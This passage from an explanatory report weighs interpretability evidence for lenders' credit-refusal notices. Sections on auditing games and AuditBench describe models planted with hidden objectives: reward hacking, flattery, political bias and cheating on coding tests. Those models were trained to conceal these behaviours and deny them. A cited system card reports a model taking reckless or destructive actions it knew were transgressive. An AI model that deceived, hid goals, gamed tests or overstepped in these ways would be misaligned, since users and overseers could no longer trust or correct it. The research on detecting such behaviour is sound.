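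Models' explanations of how they use financial data also seem unreliable. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compared SHAP with models' own statements of whether each variable raised or lowered their prediction, on tasks that included loans and bankruptcy. The two agreed a little more than half the time, which is close to guessing. SHAP is an imperfect standard, but its flaws probably don't fully explain such low agreement. As with feature labels, the lender can use stated reasons to decide which edits to test, but should not copy them into a notice.

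### Networks trained to be readable

A newer idea is to train a network so that its circuits are small enough to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

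On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One circuit, which predicts whether a closing quotation mark should be single or double, has nine connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another encodes whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the text.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this signal and make the model close a nested list too early, which is what happened. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

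Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability, and doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable ones. Interpreting each circuit took a researcher about a day, even though the team had chosen circuits that seemed simple. Barez and colleagues report that it is still hard to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues have also linked a sparse model to an ordinary one so that changes in the first carry over to the second. This might one day let a lender pair its existing model with an interpretable one, but the results are preliminary.

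Even a sparse model is only partly readable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model describe when each weight in a sample matters, then tested the descriptions on new text. The descriptions held up for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Each description identifies the contexts where a weight has an effect but does not fully explain what the weight does there.

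### What each method would tell the applicant

The table gives a sentence that each method might produce about our applicant. The scorecard and the sparse network are different models, so their sentences explain their own refusals.

| Method | Sentence in the letter | How it could be wrong or unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| Edited form | "We would have approved a loan of 85% of the property's value, with your other circumstances unchanged." | The edit was unrealistic, or the lender has since changed its model |
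| SHAP | "Compared with our average applicant, your loan-to-value ratio counted against you most, followed by your credit score." | Another baseline reverses the order |
| Scorecard | "You scored 105 points and needed 145, and you lost most of them on your loan-to-value ratio." | The scorecard ignored something relevant in the file |
| Model's stated reasons | "Your deposit is too small for a loan of this size." | The model wrote this but relied on something else |
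| Weight-sparse network | "Our model refuses applicants with a credit score below 660, and yours is 640." | No such network can yet handle a real mortgage file |
| Attribution graph | "Features that we interpret as a low credit score contributed most to the refusal." | The label is wrong, or another dictionary gives a different account |

Of these, only the edited form shows the applicant what would have been enough. For an American notice, the lender could shorten it to "loan-to-value ratio" and add the credit score after testing that too. The sentence from the attribution graph is the hardest to verify and the least useful to the applicant.

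### When to look inside

For most letters, then, internal evidence adds nothing that the law requires, and it would bring in all the doubts about labels and reproducibility.

Internal evidence can help when a stated reason is hard to test by editing the input. Suppose the model writes that it refused because the applicant's covering letter seemed evasive. The lender can't make the letter less evasive without changing many other things about it. If an analyst can find a feature that reliably tracks evasiveness, ablating it would test whether that impression affected the decision. Internal evidence can also help determine whether a model "considered" a fact that could not have changed the outcome, as with the lender's two programs that always give the same answer.

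Hidden proxies are a more contested case. Editing a form reveals only the factors that somebody thinks to edit, a limit Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge. By contrast, Ahsan and Wallace's dictionary revealed associations with race without anyone having to suggest them, and Karvonen and Marks's edit to the activations pointed to a college as a proxy for race.

However, tests from the outside can detect hidden biases. When Arcuschin and colleagues planted secret biases in a model, their method caught 85% of them. They also found that one model favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish, and a follow-up test with edited CVs suggested that this was partly due to ethnicity or culture, not just knowledge of another language. Tripathy and Buckmann compared both approvals and margins between names within each band of credit scores. Comparing margins can detect a disadvantage too small to change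 any decision in the sample.

The best argument for looking inside a model is that it can help predict decisions on applications nobody has tested. Two models can make the same decision on every test application but work differently, so their decisions may differ on the next one. If a validator discovered that the mortgage model averages warning signs over the whole file, she could predict that a risky applicant would be approved after attaching 40 pages of harmless bank statements. She could confirm this by rerunning the model, but without knowing the mechanism she might never think of adding the pages. Sengupta and colleagues want auditors, certifiers and insurers to rely on this kind of evidence, though they concede that it takes a great deal of computing power and expert labour.

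Such a prediction would help a validator, but not an applicant who has already been refused. Gao and colleagues made theirs by reading a six-channel circuit in a small model designed to be interpretable, but the lender's model is larger and was not designed that way.

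## What would an auditor need before relying on this evidence?

A validator can use a model's mechanism as a lead, for example by attaching 40 pages of bank statements to a risky application and rerunning the model to see whether the decision changes. She loses little if she has misread the mechanism, because she tests it against the model's decision. A lender that files the same mechanism as proof of compliance has no such safeguard, so an error in the analysis goes into the file and may go unnoticed until an applicant complains.

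A tool can be useful for finding leads without being reliable enough to serve as proof. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites a study in which probes caught 95–99% of a model's strategically deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones. If 100 out of 100,000 responses were deceptive, the probes would catch 95 to 99 of them but also flag 999 honest ones. An investigator would then have about 1,100 responses to read instead of 100,000. But only about 9% of the flags would be right, so an auditor couldn't treat a flag as proof of deception.

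### Looking for what a model hides

Researchers test the investigative use with *auditing games*, in which a team receives a model with a planted flaw and has to identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. The model had a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by means its developers did not intend, and had been trained to conceal this. Three of the four human teams found the objective. According to Seth and Sankarapu, teams with interpretability tools did materially better than the team that had no access to data. The data may explain the difference, so this comparison doesn't isolate what sparse autoencoders contributed. One model and four teams is also a small sample.

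People can't replay such a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator instead. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess to it, which gave 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and an attempt succeeded if any of them was right.

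With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. It used a second language model to write varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text instead of in the usual chat format. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall. On models with the stronger training against confessing, tools that used internals did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

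In one case, SAEs helped the investigator detect a model's scepticism of AI regulation. The investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and 8 of 16 with SAEs, where features related to AI governance prompted questions about policy. Some tools that needed no access to the model's internals reached 15 of 16. In another case, the model cheated on coding tests and SAE features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating.

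Bad leads can also make an investigator less successful. When Sheshadri and colleagues let the investigator steer models towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and success fell to 22.3%. A stronger investigator might make better use of all these tools, but planted behaviours may be easier to find inside a network than ones that emerge in ordinary training. A lender should therefore look for hidden behaviour with varied test applications first, and use SAEs to suggest tests it hasn't thought of.

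Developers already investigate models by analysing their internals. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". Its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Tests of behaviour can establish that the actions occur, but the claim about awareness depends on how Anthropic's researchers interpret the activations, and outsiders can't repeat that analysis without the weights. The finding justifies further investigation, but an auditor would need much more evidence before accepting it as proof.

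### Proposed standards of proof

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, take their standard from economics, where researchers who claim a causal effect normally state the conditions under which their data would reveal it. They want anyone who makes a causal claim about a network to

1. say in the abstract that the claim is causal;
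2. name the strategy that supports it;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
4. test each core assumption, show how much the result depends on it, or say what finding would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

For example, the analyst measured a rise in our applicant's margin from -1.2 to +0.1 when she removed the low credit score features. To conclude that these features carried the score's influence, she also has to assume that removing them did not cause the network to use a new route. If she writes this assumption down, the auditor can ask how she tested it and see what would remain if it failed. The credit score would still have mattered, because editing the form shows that, but perhaps not through those features.

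Six of the 10 papers in Lin and Liu's audit discussed their assumptions in part, but none had a dedicated section for them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating what the claim assumed, and three more did so partly. An extension to 30 papers also found no dedicated section, but this adds little because the coders read titles, abstracts and publication details, where a section of the main text would be unlikely to appear. They also agreed only modestly on how well papers disclosed their assumptions (kappa 0.26). An auditor can't check an assumption that nobody has written down, so the case for requiring disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. A lender could still paste the same assumptions into every file, and Lin and Liu concede that dedicated sections might become performative.

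Lan and colleagues propose developing standards from experience instead. Researchers would post replications, failed attempts and criticisms on an online platform at any time, and the recurring lessons would become guidelines that remain open to revision. They compare these guidelines with MIAME, which specifies the minimum that biologists must report about a microarray experiment. Their draft guidelines include testing on random cases instead of favourable ones and reporting negative results.

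The most useful part for auditors is the proposal to link every claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If researchers found that employment features in a public dictionary were mislabelled, every lender using those labels would get a warning. But the platform has no users yet, and Lan and colleagues leave open who would enforce the guidelines and how anyone would check the largest models. They also say that nobody should trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice. For now, auditors can use the guidelines as a list of questions.

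Sengupta and colleagues go further in their proposal for mechanistic evidence. Systems could keep unalterable logs that trace decisions to circuits, certifiers could repeat standard interventions on each new version, and insurers could assess the robustness of safety-critical circuits. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that the necessary tools, training and institutions don't exist at scale. The logs would also be hard to rely on while two competent analysts can find different circuits for the same decision.

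An insurer pricing cover against wrong refusal letters also needs to know how often the letters are wrong. It could pick 200 letters at random and test their stated reasons on edited forms. If 6 were wrong, the error rate would be about 3%. A circuit diagram doesn't provide this rate, though it might help the insurer anticipate when the rate will change.

A year later, two of the paper's three authors, Seth and Sankarapu, took the more cautious position that mechanistic interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the verification gap by itself. They think auditors need internal evidence for claims that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive, because a model that hides such a property during tests looks the same as one that lacks it. They consider behavioural tests sufficient for claims that a model's bias is limited or that it is robust. Most of what a lender has to show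 about a credit model is of this second kind, so even advocates of mechanistic evidence give lenders little reason to file any.

### A file for one claim

The evasive covering letter, whose tone is hard to edit, is one of the exceptions. Suppose the mortgage model often describes a letter as evasive, and the lender repeats this reason in its refusal notices. A supervisor asks how the lender knows the reason is true. An analyst has found features in the model that respond to evasive wording, and the lender wants to file them as evidence.

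| Entry | What the file contains | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Digital fingerprints of the weights, prompt, dictionary and software | Evidence about a different system |
| Claim and scope | "When our notice cites the covering letter, these features lowered the margin by at least 0.3 in at least 90% of cases"; home loans, letters in English | Stretching a result to untested cases |
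| Assumptions | The features respond to evasive wording rather than length; removing them opens no unused route; a test of each | A sound measurement with a wrong interpretation |
| Settings declared in advance | Dictionary, ablation method, reference group and pass mark, dated before the test | Picking the settings that pass |
| Random control | The same analysis on a randomized model, and the same test on randomly chosen features | An effect that almost any features would show |
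| Held-out interventions | Results on 200 applications that the auditor chose after the lender fixed its settings | An explanation that fits only its own examples |
| Independent rerun | The auditor's results, including those from other defensible settings | Errors and favourable choices |
| Expiry | The end date, and the changes that end the evidence sooner | Relying on evidence about an old model |

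The lender's claim must not go beyond what its experiment shows. Hu and colleagues distinguish between showing that a component matters and showing what it does. In their example, zebra finches stop singing normally when researchers suddenly silence one brain region, but recover after permanent damage to it. The sudden silencing disrupts other circuits, so the immediate effect exaggerates the region's own role. If removing the evasive-wording features raises the margin, the lender can say that those features counted against the applicant. The lender would need evidence about what the features do before saying that the model "judged the applicant to be dishonest".

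A lender has to fix its settings before testing a claim, because if it tries enough of them, it will probably find one under which the claim passes. If a false claim has a 5% chance of passing under each of 20 independent settings, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real settings aren't fully independent, so the figure would be lower, but published methods offer far more than 20 combinations. The file should therefore also report what share of defensible settings support the claim, as Mahale's filability rule requires.

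If 190 of the 200 held-out applications meet the 0.3 mark, the success rate is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 91% to 97%. The claim of "at least 90%" passes because the whole interval is above 90%. With 184 successes, the rate would be 92%, but the interval would extend down to 87%, so the auditor should ask for more cases. Even a rate of 95% means one notice in 20 cites the letter without adequate support. Once the analyst has fixed the features, testing another refusal takes only one extra run of the model, so the lender can check each notice before sending it.

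The random control takes more computation than it might seem, because a dictionary trained on the real model doesn't fit a randomized copy and each copy needs its own. At Ameisen and colleagues' estimate of 210 chip-hours for a model with 2 billion parameters, 20 copies would take 4,200 chip-hours. A lender could reasonably use one or two randomized models, which would reveal only gross failures, and compare the chosen features with many random sets of features that are about equally active. If removing the random sets also moved the margin by 0.3 in most cases, the result for the chosen features would mean little.

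The evidence should expire whenever the weights, prompt or dictionary change. Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments showed why prompt changes matter. After a small update, the auditor could repeat the tests of the same features on new applications and extend the evidence's validity if the tests pass.

### Whether the auditor can get in

An auditor needs the model's weights to rerun the analysis independently, but the right to see them is much weaker than the ambitions of AI law might suggest. Seth and Sankarapu compiled 21 governance instruments and compared the access that each one's evidence assumes with the access outside evaluators routinely get under voluntary agreements. None of their seven main cases gave evaluators enough access for every claim. California's SB-53, for example, relies on disclosure and incident reports, after legislators dropped the third-party safety determinations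 in an earlier bill. Singapore's AI Verify, which connects principles to tests and questionnaires, came closest to a match, but its tests are behavioural.

Standards for the explanation itself are just as loose. Seth and Sankarapu point out that Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no fidelity threshold or verification method, so a heat map of influential words could satisfy it even if the map didn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

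Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments in their survey against the legal text. Their judgement that a gap exists also depends on how much they read into a law. For example, their table records SB-53 as accepting behavioural tests and documents, but a diagram in the same paper places its requirements at the level of access to model internals. The survey concerns independent evaluators, and courts and supervisors can have stronger powers. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment lets courts and data protection authorities see claimed trade secrets, but it gives no such right to an auditor hired by the lender, whose access depends on the contract.

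Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which an outside verifier would run the tests inside a *trusted execution environment*, secure hardware that keeps the model's weights hidden. The developer would supply a probe, a patching result, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent body would set minimum scores, and computing time would be limited to perhaps one day on an H100 chip. The verifier would publish the result even if the rerun failed. They consider probes and smaller patching experiments feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, a range that could well include a lender's model. Full patching on models above 405 billion parameters remains an aspiration.

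The pilot protects trade secrets better than it prevents developers from making choices that favour them. The verifier follows the developer's own code, so she can catch a false result but would repeat a convenient choice of settings. An auditor should also run her own analysis. A developer could even train a model to have a tidy circuit that passes the test but contributes little to its decisions in real use. Seth and Sankarapu hope that requiring three kinds of evidence will make this harder. They accept that the pilot might only replace one fragile form of assurance with another. If the results aren't reproducible, they want governments to narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

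Lenders that rent a model through a vendor's online service have the least control. They can edit forms but cannot look inside the model, and the vendor may change it without telling them. A lender's contract could require the vendor to run the auditor's 200 interventions and announce every update, but a small customer may lack the bargaining power. Otherwise, the lender can choose a model with public weights or make only claims that it can test from the outside. With that second option, it would cite evasiveness in the covering-letter case only if edited letters supported the claim, and preferably would not let the model use the letter's tone at all.
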